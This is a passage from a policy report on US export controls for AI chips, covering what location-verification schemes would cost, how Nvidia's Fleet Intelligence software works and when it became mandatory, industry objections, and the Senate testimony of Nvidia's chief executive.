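The government has published less about large sales to the Gulf. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised chip purchases by G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a powerful product in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Commerce said the approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance, but its announcement did not set out the requirements.

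The terms may resemble those of BIS's 2024 programme for trusted data centres. They could also include location checks, which Blackwell's attestation would have made technically plausible.

Even if the licences require location checks, keeping the terms confidential weakens their effect on the wider market. Nvidia would know what its customers needed, but AMD or a smaller chipmaker might not learn that location checks had helped to win approval. If the condition were published, every chipmaker would know what to build before its customers applied for licences.

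### What happened to the AI Action Plan's recommendation

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 came closer to endorsing a chip feature than any of these approvals did. It recommended that Commerce, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to explore using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips to make sure that the chips were not in countries of concern.

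The plan told the agencies to "explore" these features, not to require them. It set no deadline, no accuracy standard and no reward for chipmakers that offered them. The phrase "new and existing" also left open whether firmware updates to current chips would be enough or whether chipmakers should design features into later chips.

BIS has published two major rules on AI chip exports since then. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales does not adopt the recommendation, and the official summary of the remote-access rule does not mention it. In March 2026, Representative Moolenaar was still presenting the Chip Security Act as the way to implement the recommendation, which suggests Commerce had not yet done so. Commerce may have continued discussions with chipmakers in private, but a company deciding whether to pay for location verification could not count on those discussions to increase its sales.

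The plan also called for closer monitoring of where chips end up in countries with a high risk of diversion. This recommendation has had a clearer follow-up, as the November rule now requires licences for five such countries. The licence requirement gives BIS more information before a sale, although the plan was concerned with checks afterwards.

### Sorting the terms by what they ask for

The table sorts the published terms by what someone would have to supply or do. "Software" and "hardware" mean features for verifying a chip's location or integrity, not the ordinary tools companies use to screen customers.

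| Rule, approval or recommendation | Paperwork | Inspection or test | Software | Hardware feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access licences | Ownership checks and licence applications | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Five-country licences | Applications, or reports on sales to American buyers | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
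| Foundry rules | Evidence about the designer and the chip | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| H200 sales to China | Supply figures, user lists and a description of site security | Laboratory test before export; BIS may check certifications | None | None |
| G42 and Humain approvals | Reporting, details not public | BIS monitoring, methods not public | Not public | Not public |
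| AI Action Plan | None for exporters | More monitoring after export | Explore location verification | Possibly, if existing features are not enough |

Nvidia's plan to require cloud operators outside the United States to use location software does not belong in the table, because it is company policy and not a published term of export approval.

The laboratory test for H200s is the easiest place to add a check on a security feature. The laboratory already has a sample of chips, so it could also confirm that each one gives a valid signed reply, probably at little extra cost. Nvidia's current location software does not support the H200, so the company would first have to provide suitable firmware, and BIS would have to make the signature a condition of export.

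## What does verification cost, and how much smuggling does it find?

Ping-based verification is cheap compared with the chips it would check. Published estimates put the firmware at under $1 million and the trusted servers at up to $12.5 million a year, roughly the price of 500 H100s. The amount of smuggling it would uncover is much less certain, because many diverted chips may never answer a ping and officials may not have time to follow up every alert. In a comparison that Georgetown's CSET published in October 2026, pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did.

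### What each part costs and who would pay

The firmware is cheap because the chipmaker doesn't have to invent much. Companies already use attestation commercially, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) describes a pilot in which Nvidia estimated where chips were without modifying them.

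Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million, enough to pay about four engineers $250,000 each for a year, and expect the method to be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates it would take two to four years, and a project that long could easily cost more than $1 million.

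The estimates for servers vary more. IAPS's 2024 estimates, which it called "extremely tentative", were $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each landmark server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those rates, three dozen servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years. This fits IAPS's conclusion that a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the same figure from IAPS.

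Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone. They credit it to the 2024 IAPS paper, but that paper's summary gives the lower figure. A bigger network would explain only part of the difference. Even 500 servers would cost at most $3.25 million a year to run at IAPS's 2024 rates, so the top of the newer range also implies more expensive servers, at about $25,000 each per year.

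The number of servers needed depends on how precisely a chip must be located. IAPS thought several dozen would be enough to show that a chip was outside the restricted countries. A later IAPS design note cites studies that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. It recommends placing more landmarks near the borders of restricted countries.

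BIS would pay for investigating alerts. CBO (2026) expects BIS to need $12 million for ten more staff, or roughly $240,000 per employee per year, though those staff would also have other duties.

| Cost | Who would mainly pay | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and software | Chipmaker | Under $1 million (2026), if existing chips have the necessary hardware |
| Landmark servers | Chipmaker or government | Under $1 million over several years for the whole system (2024); $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers alone (2026) |
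| Running the service | Whoever operates the landmarks | Partly included in the server estimates |
| Connecting the chips | Chip owner | No separate estimate |
| Investigating alerts | BIS | Part of CBO's $12 million |
| New silicon or packaging | Chipmaker at first, then probably its customers | No dollar estimate |

Besides keeping the servers running, the service's operator has to recalibrate the landmarks as networks change, and chip owners have to open their firewalls to the service's messages. For data centres close to a restricted country, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding satellite measurements. Chip owners would probably have to install antennas, and the operator would have to pay for satellite access.

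A chipmaker may also pay some of the inspection costs. Udinmwen reports that Nvidia will send inspectors to overseas cloud operators and require them to run its location software.

### CSET's comparison of pings and inspections

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared only physical inspections and pings, the two methods that met all four of their criteria. For each of more than 10 million scenarios, they modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

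The most likely reason is that a landmark network costs nearly the same whether it checks 10,000 chips or a million, whereas every extra site needs another inspection. Pings should therefore do best when many chips are spread over many sites. Their advantage shrinks if few chips can respond to them or if inspections are cheap.

A result this consistent is good evidence about which method to try first. It is weaker evidence that pings are worth paying for, because a method can rank first in every scenario and still find very little smuggling in some of them. The detections also come from a model rather than from observed cases.

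Counting detections also leaves out deterrence. A system that deterred every smuggler would find no diverted chips, so it would look like a waste of money. Feldgoise said the added cost of evading checks could deter some smugglers, but that the exact size of the effect is "unknowable".

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 foreign buyers own 500 covered chips each, and 50 of them are front companies that send all their chips to China. Then 25,000 of the 500,000 chips are diverted, a rate of 5 per cent. Real buyers vary in size, and the true rate is unknown. More than a third of the chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported are unaccounted for, so the rate at a single company could be far higher than 5 per cent.

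The other assumptions are:

- **Coverage:** 60 per cent of buyers, honest or not, have chips that support pings.
- **Detection:** All the covered front companies cause alerts, and investigators confirm diversion at half of them.
- **False alarms:** 10 per cent of the covered honest buyers also cause an alert that needs investigating.
- **Costs:** The firmware costs $1 million, the servers $7.5 million (the middle of the 2026 range), running the service $2 million, and each investigation $50,000.

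Thirty of the 50 front companies have chips that support pings, and so do 570 of the 950 honest buyers. Investigators therefore get 30 real alerts and 57 false ones, and the 87 cases cost $4.35 million. They confirm diversion at 15 companies, which had 7,500 chips. The first-year cost per diverted chip found is:

($1 million + $7.5 million + $2 million + $4.35 million) ÷ 7,500 ≈ $2,000

That is about 8 per cent of the price of an H100, if each costs $25,000. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* uses this price, valuing 1,700 of them at $42.5 million. But a chip that has reached China will probably stay there even if it is found, so the money mostly buys the chance to prosecute the people responsible and to stop the front company's next order.

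The result is sensitive to most of the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Diverted chips found | Total cost | Cost per chip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | $14.9 million | $2,000 |
| Servers cost $2.5 million | 7,500 | $9.9 million | $1,300 |
| Servers cost $12.5 million | 7,500 | $19.9 million | $2,600 |
| Coverage is 20% | 2,500 | $12.0 million | $4,800 |
| Diversion rate is 1% | 1,500 | $13.8 million | $9,200 |
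| Investigators confirm 10% of real cases | 1,500 | $14.9 million | $9,900 |
| The last three together | 100 | $11.6 million | $116,000 |

The price of the servers matters least, although it has the best published estimates. In the worst case, finding a diverted chip costs more than four times as much as buying one.

Physical inspections would cover all 1,000 buyers, including those with older chips. If each inspection cost $50,000 and exposed half the front companies, BIS would spend $50 million to find 12,500 chips, or $4,000 per chip. Inspections would find more chips than pings would, but at twice the cost per chip.

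That ranking would reverse if an inspection cost less than about $25,000. If there were twice as many buyers and the landmark network cost the same, the threshold would fall to about $16,000. CSET found no scenario in which inspections ranked higher, so presumably it either did not test such cheap inspections with so few buyers or counted the costs differently.

### What lowers the yield

The example assumes that front companies are as likely as honest buyers to have chips that support pings, but smugglers could choose chips that don't. Nvidia's pilot started with Blackwell, and Evertiq reported at the time that the company was still considering whether to include older chips. If 60 per cent of honest buyers had supported chips but only 20 per cent of front companies did, the system would find 2,500 diverted chips at a cost of about $5,500 each.

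A buyer might also try to remove the feature by reinstalling old firmware. H100s appear to have protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

A chip that never connects may still be legal. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China, where Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If BIS treated every unconnected chip as suspect, that stockpile alone could produce about 600,000 alerts. Asking owners to report chips in storage would remove many of these alerts, but smugglers could file the same report, so BIS would have to check some warehouses in person.

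A chip that is where its owner says it is can also fail a check because the network is slow. IAPS found that a message's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow could come from a chip anywhere on Earth. IAPS's design note recommends taking about 20 measurements at a time, using the fastest, and raising an alert only if the results look suspicious over hours or days. The extra measurements cost very little, whereas each false alarm in the example costs $50,000.

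BIS might not have enough staff to investigate all 87 cases. At $240,000 per employee per year, a $50,000 case takes one person about 11 weeks, so BIS would need 18 people to handle them in a year. If it had only ten, they could handle 48 cases and would find about 4,100 chips instead of 7,500, at a higher cost of about $3,100 each. Hiring the other eight would cost about $2 million a year, far less than the servers. Avellar and Grunewald note that the administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, but they doubt that even this would fully close its resource gap.

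Renting also lowers the yield of location verification, because no hardware is diverted. Crawford notes that Chinese firms don't always need to receive the chips they use. If all 50 front companies in the example kept their chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, every chip would pass its location check. Better detection of smuggling could push some Chinese buyers towards renting.

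### IAPS's other near-term methods

Avellar and Grunewald list ten methods that they think BIS or companies could put in place within about a year. They give a dollar estimate only for pings. They judged the other costs qualitatively, considering direct expense, the burden on companies and the difficulty for BIS. The effectiveness ratings are also their own judgement, not test results.

| Method | Who would do the work | Effectiveness | Main source of cost |
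|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Chipmakers, exporters and chip owners | High | Servers and firmware |
| On-site inspections | BIS or accredited auditors | High | Travel and skilled staff |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditors, chip owners and US embassies | High | Secure storage, trained staff and spare chips |
| Video inspections with fixed cameras | BIS or auditors | Medium | Secure cameras and staff time |
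| Video walkthroughs | BIS or auditors, with data-centre staff | Medium | Staff time |
| Export document checks | Exporters, auditors or BIS | Low | Document review |
| Enhanced customer checks | Exporters or auditors | Medium | Ownership research and screening software |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditors and BIS | Medium | Auditors' fees and a reporting system |
| Checks on a customer's line of business | Exporters, cloud companies or auditors | Low | Research in local records |
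| Audits of rented computing power | Cloud companies and auditors | Medium | Compiling usage and billing records |

Using accredited auditors could move much of the cost from BIS to companies, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

Random return requests could be cheaper than pings. Suppose BIS asked each of the 1,000 buyers to return five randomly chosen chips, at $1,000 per chip, or $5 million in total. None of the 50 front companies could send the requested chips. If a tenth of the honest buyers also missed the deadline, BIS would have 145 cases to investigate, at a total cost of $7.25 million. If it confirmed diversion at half of the front companies, it would find 12,500 diverted chips. The requests and investigations together would cost about $980 per diverted chip found.

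This leaves out the cost of a chip register and of preparing embassies to store and examine the chips, which Avellar and Grunewald call a "meaningful administrative investment". They suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The calculation also assumes that embassy staff would recognise a substitute chip. CSET left mail-in inspections out of its cost comparison because it did not think they were secure enough. If front companies diverted only a tenth of their chips, five requests would have a 59 per cent chance of missing every diverted chip.

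Video inspections could expose fewer front companies and still be good value. At $10,000 each, inspecting all 1,000 buyers would cost $10 million. If the inspections exposed ten of the 50 front companies, they would cost $2,000 per diverted chip, the same as pings. However, the companies diverting chips may also be the most willing to fake a video feed.

Inspections do not find chips at undeclared sites. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it relied on inspecting particular facilities. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that would mean comparing inspection results with shipping records and company ownership.

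Customer and document checks work mostly before the sale. Stopping a front company from buying chips prevents diversion but doesn't add to the count of diverted chips found, so cost per diversion prevented is a fairer measure. If enhanced checks cost $5,000 per buyer, or $5 million in all, they would need to stop five of the 50 front companies to match the $2,000 per chip for pings.

Even a low-rated check can occasionally catch a large case. In the Super Micro case, comparing the front company's huge orders with its actual business might have raised suspicion before any servers left. Avellar and Grunewald expect sophisticated smugglers to evade this check by setting up or buying a company whose business would justify the order.

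Audits of rented computing power are the only method on the list aimed at remote use. Export rules did not directly regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald finished their paper, but the November 2026 remote-access rule now regulates it above 12 million TPP. Their proposed audit adds up all the calculations a customer has run over a period. The rule limits the computing power a data centre supplies, so an auditor would instead need to check how many chips the customers could use at once. This check could reveal an unlicensed rental that every location check would miss.

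### Tamper-evident hardware

There is much less evidence about the cost of tamper-evident hardware, because chipmakers can't reliably price a part before its design is finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software-based location checks as feasible in the near term, but says that versions built into hardware with strong tamper resistance still need research and development.

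One proposal, FlexHEG, would add a secure processor to enforce rules on how the chip operates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to a chip with such a processor would probably be easy and take less than a year. Most of the cost would therefore come from the secure processor and its protection against tampering. Because these would also serve other purposes, only part of their cost should be counted as the cost of location verification.

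The hardware might also slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that no published work has yet addressed how much performance a chip loses under a design that controls all the data entering and leaving it. Even a small slowdown could cost more than the whole ping system. If a $25,000 chip ran 1 per cent slower and lost 1 per cent of its value, the loss would be $250 per chip, or $125 million across the 500,000 chips in the example. That is ten times the highest yearly estimate for the landmark servers.

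A seal on the server's case would avoid the redesign and the loss of speed, but inspections at $50,000 per visit would probably cost far more than the seal.

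## How have chipmakers responded to export rules so far?

Chipmakers have redesigned products within months when a new US rule set a numerical limit that a weaker chip could meet. They have been slower to offer features that show where a chip is. Nvidia made three chips for China between 2022 and 2024, each designed to meet the limits at the time. It announced location-checking software in December 2025 as an option for customers, and said on 30 November 2026 that it would require the software for neoclouds outside the United States. The industry's trade association has opposed making such checks a legal requirement.

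### Chips built to fit the limits

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it reached limits on both computing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. A month later Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power but slower links. In March 2023 it modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Slower links are a handicap in training large models, which companies do on many chips working together, but the H800 was still very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

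In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on link speed and began to use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and both chips exceeded the new limits. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, performs up to 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and has 814 square millimetres of silicon:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

For a chip with the H20's performance density, a lower category of 3A090 begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. For chips with a density of 3.2 or more, it begins at 1,600. Nvidia's H20 came in just under the 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density thresholds. The rules did not limit memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the original H100 and faster access to it. That made the chip good at running models, though slow at training them.

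| Chip | Introduced | What Nvidia changed | When the US restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 | Cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | October 2023 |
| H800 | March 2023 | Cut the H100's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | October 2023 |
| H20 | Early 2024 | Cut TPP from about 15,800 to 2,368 | April 2025 |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because of the chip's memory and link speeds. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion and eventually recorded $4.5 billion, for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licences.

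### Cutting performance and adding verification

These redesigns show that Nvidia will do substantial engineering work to keep a market open. It designed the H20 after losing the A800 and H800, and after seeing how quickly Washington could change the limits. The $4.5 billion charge was a loss on inventory rather than a design cost, but it gives a sense of how much Nvidia had committed to the Chinese market. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for location checks would cost under $1 million, so expense alone is a poor explanation for its absence.

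A better explanation is that only one of the two kinds of engineering made chips easier to export. Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence once its TPP was below the limit. Adding location verification to an H100 would not have changed its legal status, and BIS still publishes no rule under which it would.

A chipmaker cuts a chip's performance once, before the sale. A laboratory can confirm the change by testing a sample, and the buyer has nothing further to do. Location verification, by contrast, continues for years and needs the buyer's cooperation, or at least an open network connection. It may also expose customers whose orders the chipmaker would otherwise have gladly filled.

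Nvidia's H20 suggests how a chipmaker might respond if BIS rewarded verification. Nvidia designed the chip to fall just within the published limits and kept the performance that those limits didn't restrict. If BIS asked only for proof of the country a chip was in, a chipmaker would probably provide only that, even if a few more landmark servers would narrow the location to a city. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if companies redesigned chips around a particular limit to let China do AI, she would control the new chips the next day. A chipmaker that met a narrow location standard could reasonably fear the same treatment, which weakens the incentive to meet it.

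### Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool

Nvidia presented its software in December 2025 as a way for data centres to keep their chips running. Customers could choose to install a small program, or agent, on each server to send readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a dashboard. The announcement did not mention smuggling, but said that Nvidia's chips contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

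Nvidia told Wccftech, a technology news site, that it had already demonstrated location verification in private and that its software could indicate the country where a chip was operating. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that the software estimates location from the delay in messages between the chip and Nvidia's servers. It is reportedly about as accurate as IP geolocation, which guesses a computer's location from its network address. That is usually accurate enough to identify a country, which is all the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require.

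Nvidia made the software, by then called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. It is free to anyone who owns, operates or rents Nvidia's data-centre chips. Nvidia tested it with early customers, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the alerts and reports on the health of its chips but did not mention location. The technical post announcing the release did not mention export controls.

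Nvidia has ordinary commercial reasons to offer such software. Customers whose chips fail less often have more reason to buy from Nvidia again. Nvidia also collects anonymous fault data from many customers, which it plans to use to predict failures. It could therefore have added location checking at little extra cost, since it wanted to sell its chips with this software anyway. Most customers would have no other use for a tamper sensor.

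### What the software measures

The agent mostly collects maintenance data. Nvidia (2026) lists the chip's power, temperature, clock speed, workload and memory, along with the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. Location is not on the list, which fits the report that Nvidia's servers infer it from timing. The agent can read this information but can't change how the chip runs. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check this.

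Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to confirm that a chip is genuine and its configuration is sound. The agent collects signed measurements from the chip and sends them to Nvidia, whose service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks. Attestation for confidential computing typically happens only at start-up, so a daily check is a step towards what a regulator would want.

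The software runs on three generations of chip, but attestation works on only two of them:

| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Blackwell's successor | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia's customer guide, *RPM Installation*, describes the lack of attestation for Hopper chips as a limit of Fleet Intelligence in particular. Hopper chips can produce signed reports for other services, so Fleet Intelligence seems to lack software that Nvidia could write. For now, an H100, which is a Hopper chip, can report its temperature through Fleet Intelligence but can't prove which chip it is. Many of the chips in known smuggling cases are Hopper chips.

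Nvidia has also not explained how it connects the timing to the signature. In the method that IAPS proposed, the landmark times the signed reply itself. If Fleet Intelligence times one message and checks the signature in another, a smuggler could leave a server in Singapore to answer the timed message quickly and forward the one that needs a signature to a chip in China. Nvidia may well have prevented this, but outsiders cannot tell without a description of the method or a test of it.

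### From option to requirement

In its release of 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". It said customers could use the software to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia would also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still in permitted locations. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time, and Nvidia said the number was growing.

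That is a respectable start for software that had been on general release for six months, but it is fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia did not say how many of its chips were in use, so the share that Fleet Intelligence covers is unknown. Enrolment was optional, and the companies most willing to enrol were presumably those with the least to hide.

Voltgrid News lists several things that Nvidia left open:

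- when neoclouds must start using the software
- which generations of chip the requirement covers
- what happens to a company that declines
- whether BIS will receive any of the data outside an audit.

The most important question is what Nvidia does when a company declines. If Nvidia stops supplying the company, the requirement works much like a licence condition, except that Nvidia enforces it instead of BIS. If Nvidia only sends reminders, a front company can ignore them. Some neoclouds buy their servers from resellers and may have no contract with Nvidia, so Nvidia would have to make its server makers and distributors pass the requirement on.

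Nvidia did not define "neocloud" either. Megaspeed, which rents out computing power from Singapore, would clearly count. A trading company that orders servers and claims to use them itself might not, so smugglers could avoid the software by describing their front companies that way.

### Why Nvidia changed its policy

Nvidia had offered the software to all customers since May 2026, so technical readiness does not explain why it waited until the end of November to require it. By then, the company was under growing pressure from the remote-access rule, the Chip Security Act and the inquiry into Megaspeed.

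| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 17 November | Nvidia's board creates a committee to oversee national security and export controls |
| 19 November | The remote-access rule takes effect |
| About 23 November | The board reinstates Huang |
| 30 November | Nvidia announces the Fleet Intelligence requirement |
| 1 December | House members question Huang in private for more than 11 hours |
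| 3 December | Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee, and its chairman signals support for the Chip Security Act |

The remote-access rule gave Nvidia's customers a new reason to want proof of location, since neoclouds in five countries now usually need a licence. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. But BIS has not said that such a promise would help. The software also can't show who is renting a chip, the rule's other main focus. Nvidia's requirement covers neoclouds in Norway and Japan as well as those in the five countries.

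The Chip Security Act was closer to becoming law than ever. A company facing a likely mandate might adopt its own version early, to influence the final text or to show that a law was unnecessary. Nvidia did not endorse the bill in its release. It backed legislation to give the remote-access rule a firmer legal basis, but on smuggling it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration. The bill had also been pending for 18 months without leading Nvidia to require anything of its customers.

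The Megaspeed inquiry best explains whom Nvidia chose. Megaspeed is a neocloud outside the United States, and Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was about 50,000 lower than Megaspeed's reported imports. Daily reports from each machine would have shown much sooner that many of the chips were missing or had never come online.

The hearings best explain the timing of Nvidia's announcement. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) notes that it came on the eve of Huang's first appearance, and that he cited the software in his defence three days later. But Congress was interested before the scandal. Huang had declined to appear at a hearing on AI in June, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026), and Nvidia left Fleet Intelligence optional then.

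Nvidia could have been responding to any or all of these pressures. The order of events doesn't show which, because everything happened within about three weeks and the pressures reinforced one another. The reports about Huang drew attention to Megaspeed, prompted the hearings and made the bill more likely to pass. They may also have affected when the government released the remote-access rule, although officials must have started work on a 132-page rule before the scandal.

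Later evidence could help show why Nvidia introduced the requirement. If Congress drops the Chip Security Act and Nvidia then lets the requirement lapse, the threat of legislation was probably important. AMD sells chips under the same rule and would be covered by the same bill, but it has no connection with the Megaspeed affair. If AMD imposed a similar requirement in the coming months, that would point towards regulation as the cause. Nvidia's internal records would be more direct evidence. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

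### The trade association's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, has opposed the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements since at least July 2025. That month it joined TechNet, another industry group, in a letter calling them "burdensome", as Transformer reported. The two groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The version that the House committee approved in March 2026 gave companies more time and let them use audits. Representative Huizenga said then that the bill had benefited from industry feedback, though the letter may not have prompted the changes.

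In March 2026, the SIA called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had worked with him on the bill's technical questions, and that their reaction in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's summary of the interview adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

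Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical, and nobody else has publicly described the conversations he reports. But Nvidia's product supports him. By March 2026 the company had demonstrated location verification and announced the software to customers, so at least one SIA member could already do a basic version of what the association called potentially infeasible.

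The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The SIA represents many companies, and a task that is easy for Nvidia's Blackwell chips could be hard for a rival's, or impossible for an A100 without new hardware. "Untested" was also fair if it meant untested against people trying to cheat, since little public evidence of such testing exists even now. "Infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of what the committee's text required, because the text would have accepted periodic audits.

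Foster said he did not ask Nvidia why it wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. It may have been partly because the company saw little to gain. Transformer reported in 2025 that Nvidia regarded talk of chip tracking and talk of backdoors as the same problem, because both could make overseas customers trust it less. If Nvidia stayed out of the argument and left the SIA to object, it could avoid alarming those customers and still tell lawmakers that it would be able to comply.

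### AMD and Intel

AMD and Intel have also designed weaker chips for China, so Nvidia's practice of designing chips to stay within export thresholds is normal for the industry. In April 2025, the US imposed the same kind of licence requirement on AMD's MI308 as on Nvidia's H20, and AMD recorded a charge of about $800 million. Intel planned two weaker versions of its Gaudi 3 chip for China in 2024.

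Both companies have said much less in public about verification than Nvidia has, and neither appears to have announced a location requirement for its own customers. Both belong to the SIA, so its letters are the closest either has to a stated position. The letters are weak evidence of what either company thinks, though, because what Nvidia has reportedly said in private differs from what the SIA has said in public.

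AMD and Intel have different interests from Nvidia. If Commerce required pings, Nvidia would already have the software and more than 100,000 enrolled chips. AMD might have to build an equivalent and spread its cost over far fewer sales, which would give it more reason than Nvidia to prefer audits. Intel sells few AI chips but runs an attestation service that supports some of Nvidia's attestation, so it could gain some business from a rule that made attestation more common.

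### What Huang told the Senate

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer manufacturers and they had supplied systems to data centres and cloud companies (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

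Huang defended Nvidia by saying he believed it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. Members of both parties want to check this against what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what Nvidia was told. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

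Fleet Intelligence would make that defence harder to use. A chipmaker that receives daily reports from its customers' machines will notice when 10,000 of them stop reporting. Nvidia would then have to investigate, or risk being found to have known about diversion when it next sold to that customer. This gives a cautious chipmaker a reason not to collect the data, unless the government requires it or already suspects the company of ignoring diversion.

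Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang about companies that rent computing power to customers who may have links to China's military. Huang replied that these users were "not my customers" and that identifying end users was a real problem for Nvidia and for the world. He also said Nvidia was still investigating companies affiliated with Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about only from recent news reports. If that is true, site visits and ordinary customer checks had missed part of the business of one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Southeast Asia.

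Huang told the senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, and that it could verify chips beyond the company's immediate customers. But he said some customers and countries might not accept it. He said this three days after Nvidia announced the requirement. He did not say whether the company would give up a sale to enforce it.

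## Would foreign buyers reject chips that report their location?

Most foreign buyers would probably accept location checks for now, because the best AI chips are scarce and a check might help them get export approval. The evidence is thin, because nobody has published sales figures that separate the effect of location checks from the effects of licensing rules, shortages and national industrial policy. The industry groups that predict lost sales and the verification companies that predict extra sales both have a financial interest in the outcome.

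### The case that buyers would leave

A foreign buyer may prefer a rival to a chip that reports its location, even without believing that the chip is spying on it. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members sell American hardware and cloud services, makes this argument in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He calls allies' worries about American technology "unfounded" but expects a government tracking mandate to deepen them, and Chinese companies to respond by marketing their own chips as "tracking-free". He says some countries are already looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives.

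TechNet raises a legal concern. Many countries regulate where data may be stored and who may see it. A government that believed the US government could monitor its data centres might demand equipment under local control, even if the location system never accessed anyone's data. A cloud company with no objection of its own could then lose the right to use American chips for some customers.

Buyers may also worry about security. Joseph Hoefer, a Washington government relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that features that "call home" would give attackers a new target, and that the collected locations could reveal sensitive sites. The second risk matters more to a defence ministry than to a commercial cloud company, whose data centres are hard to hide. Sensitive sites are also often "air-gapped", or not connected to outside networks, so their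 chips couldn't answer a ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that on-site audits could cover these sites, but a defence ministry might object to audits even more than to pings.

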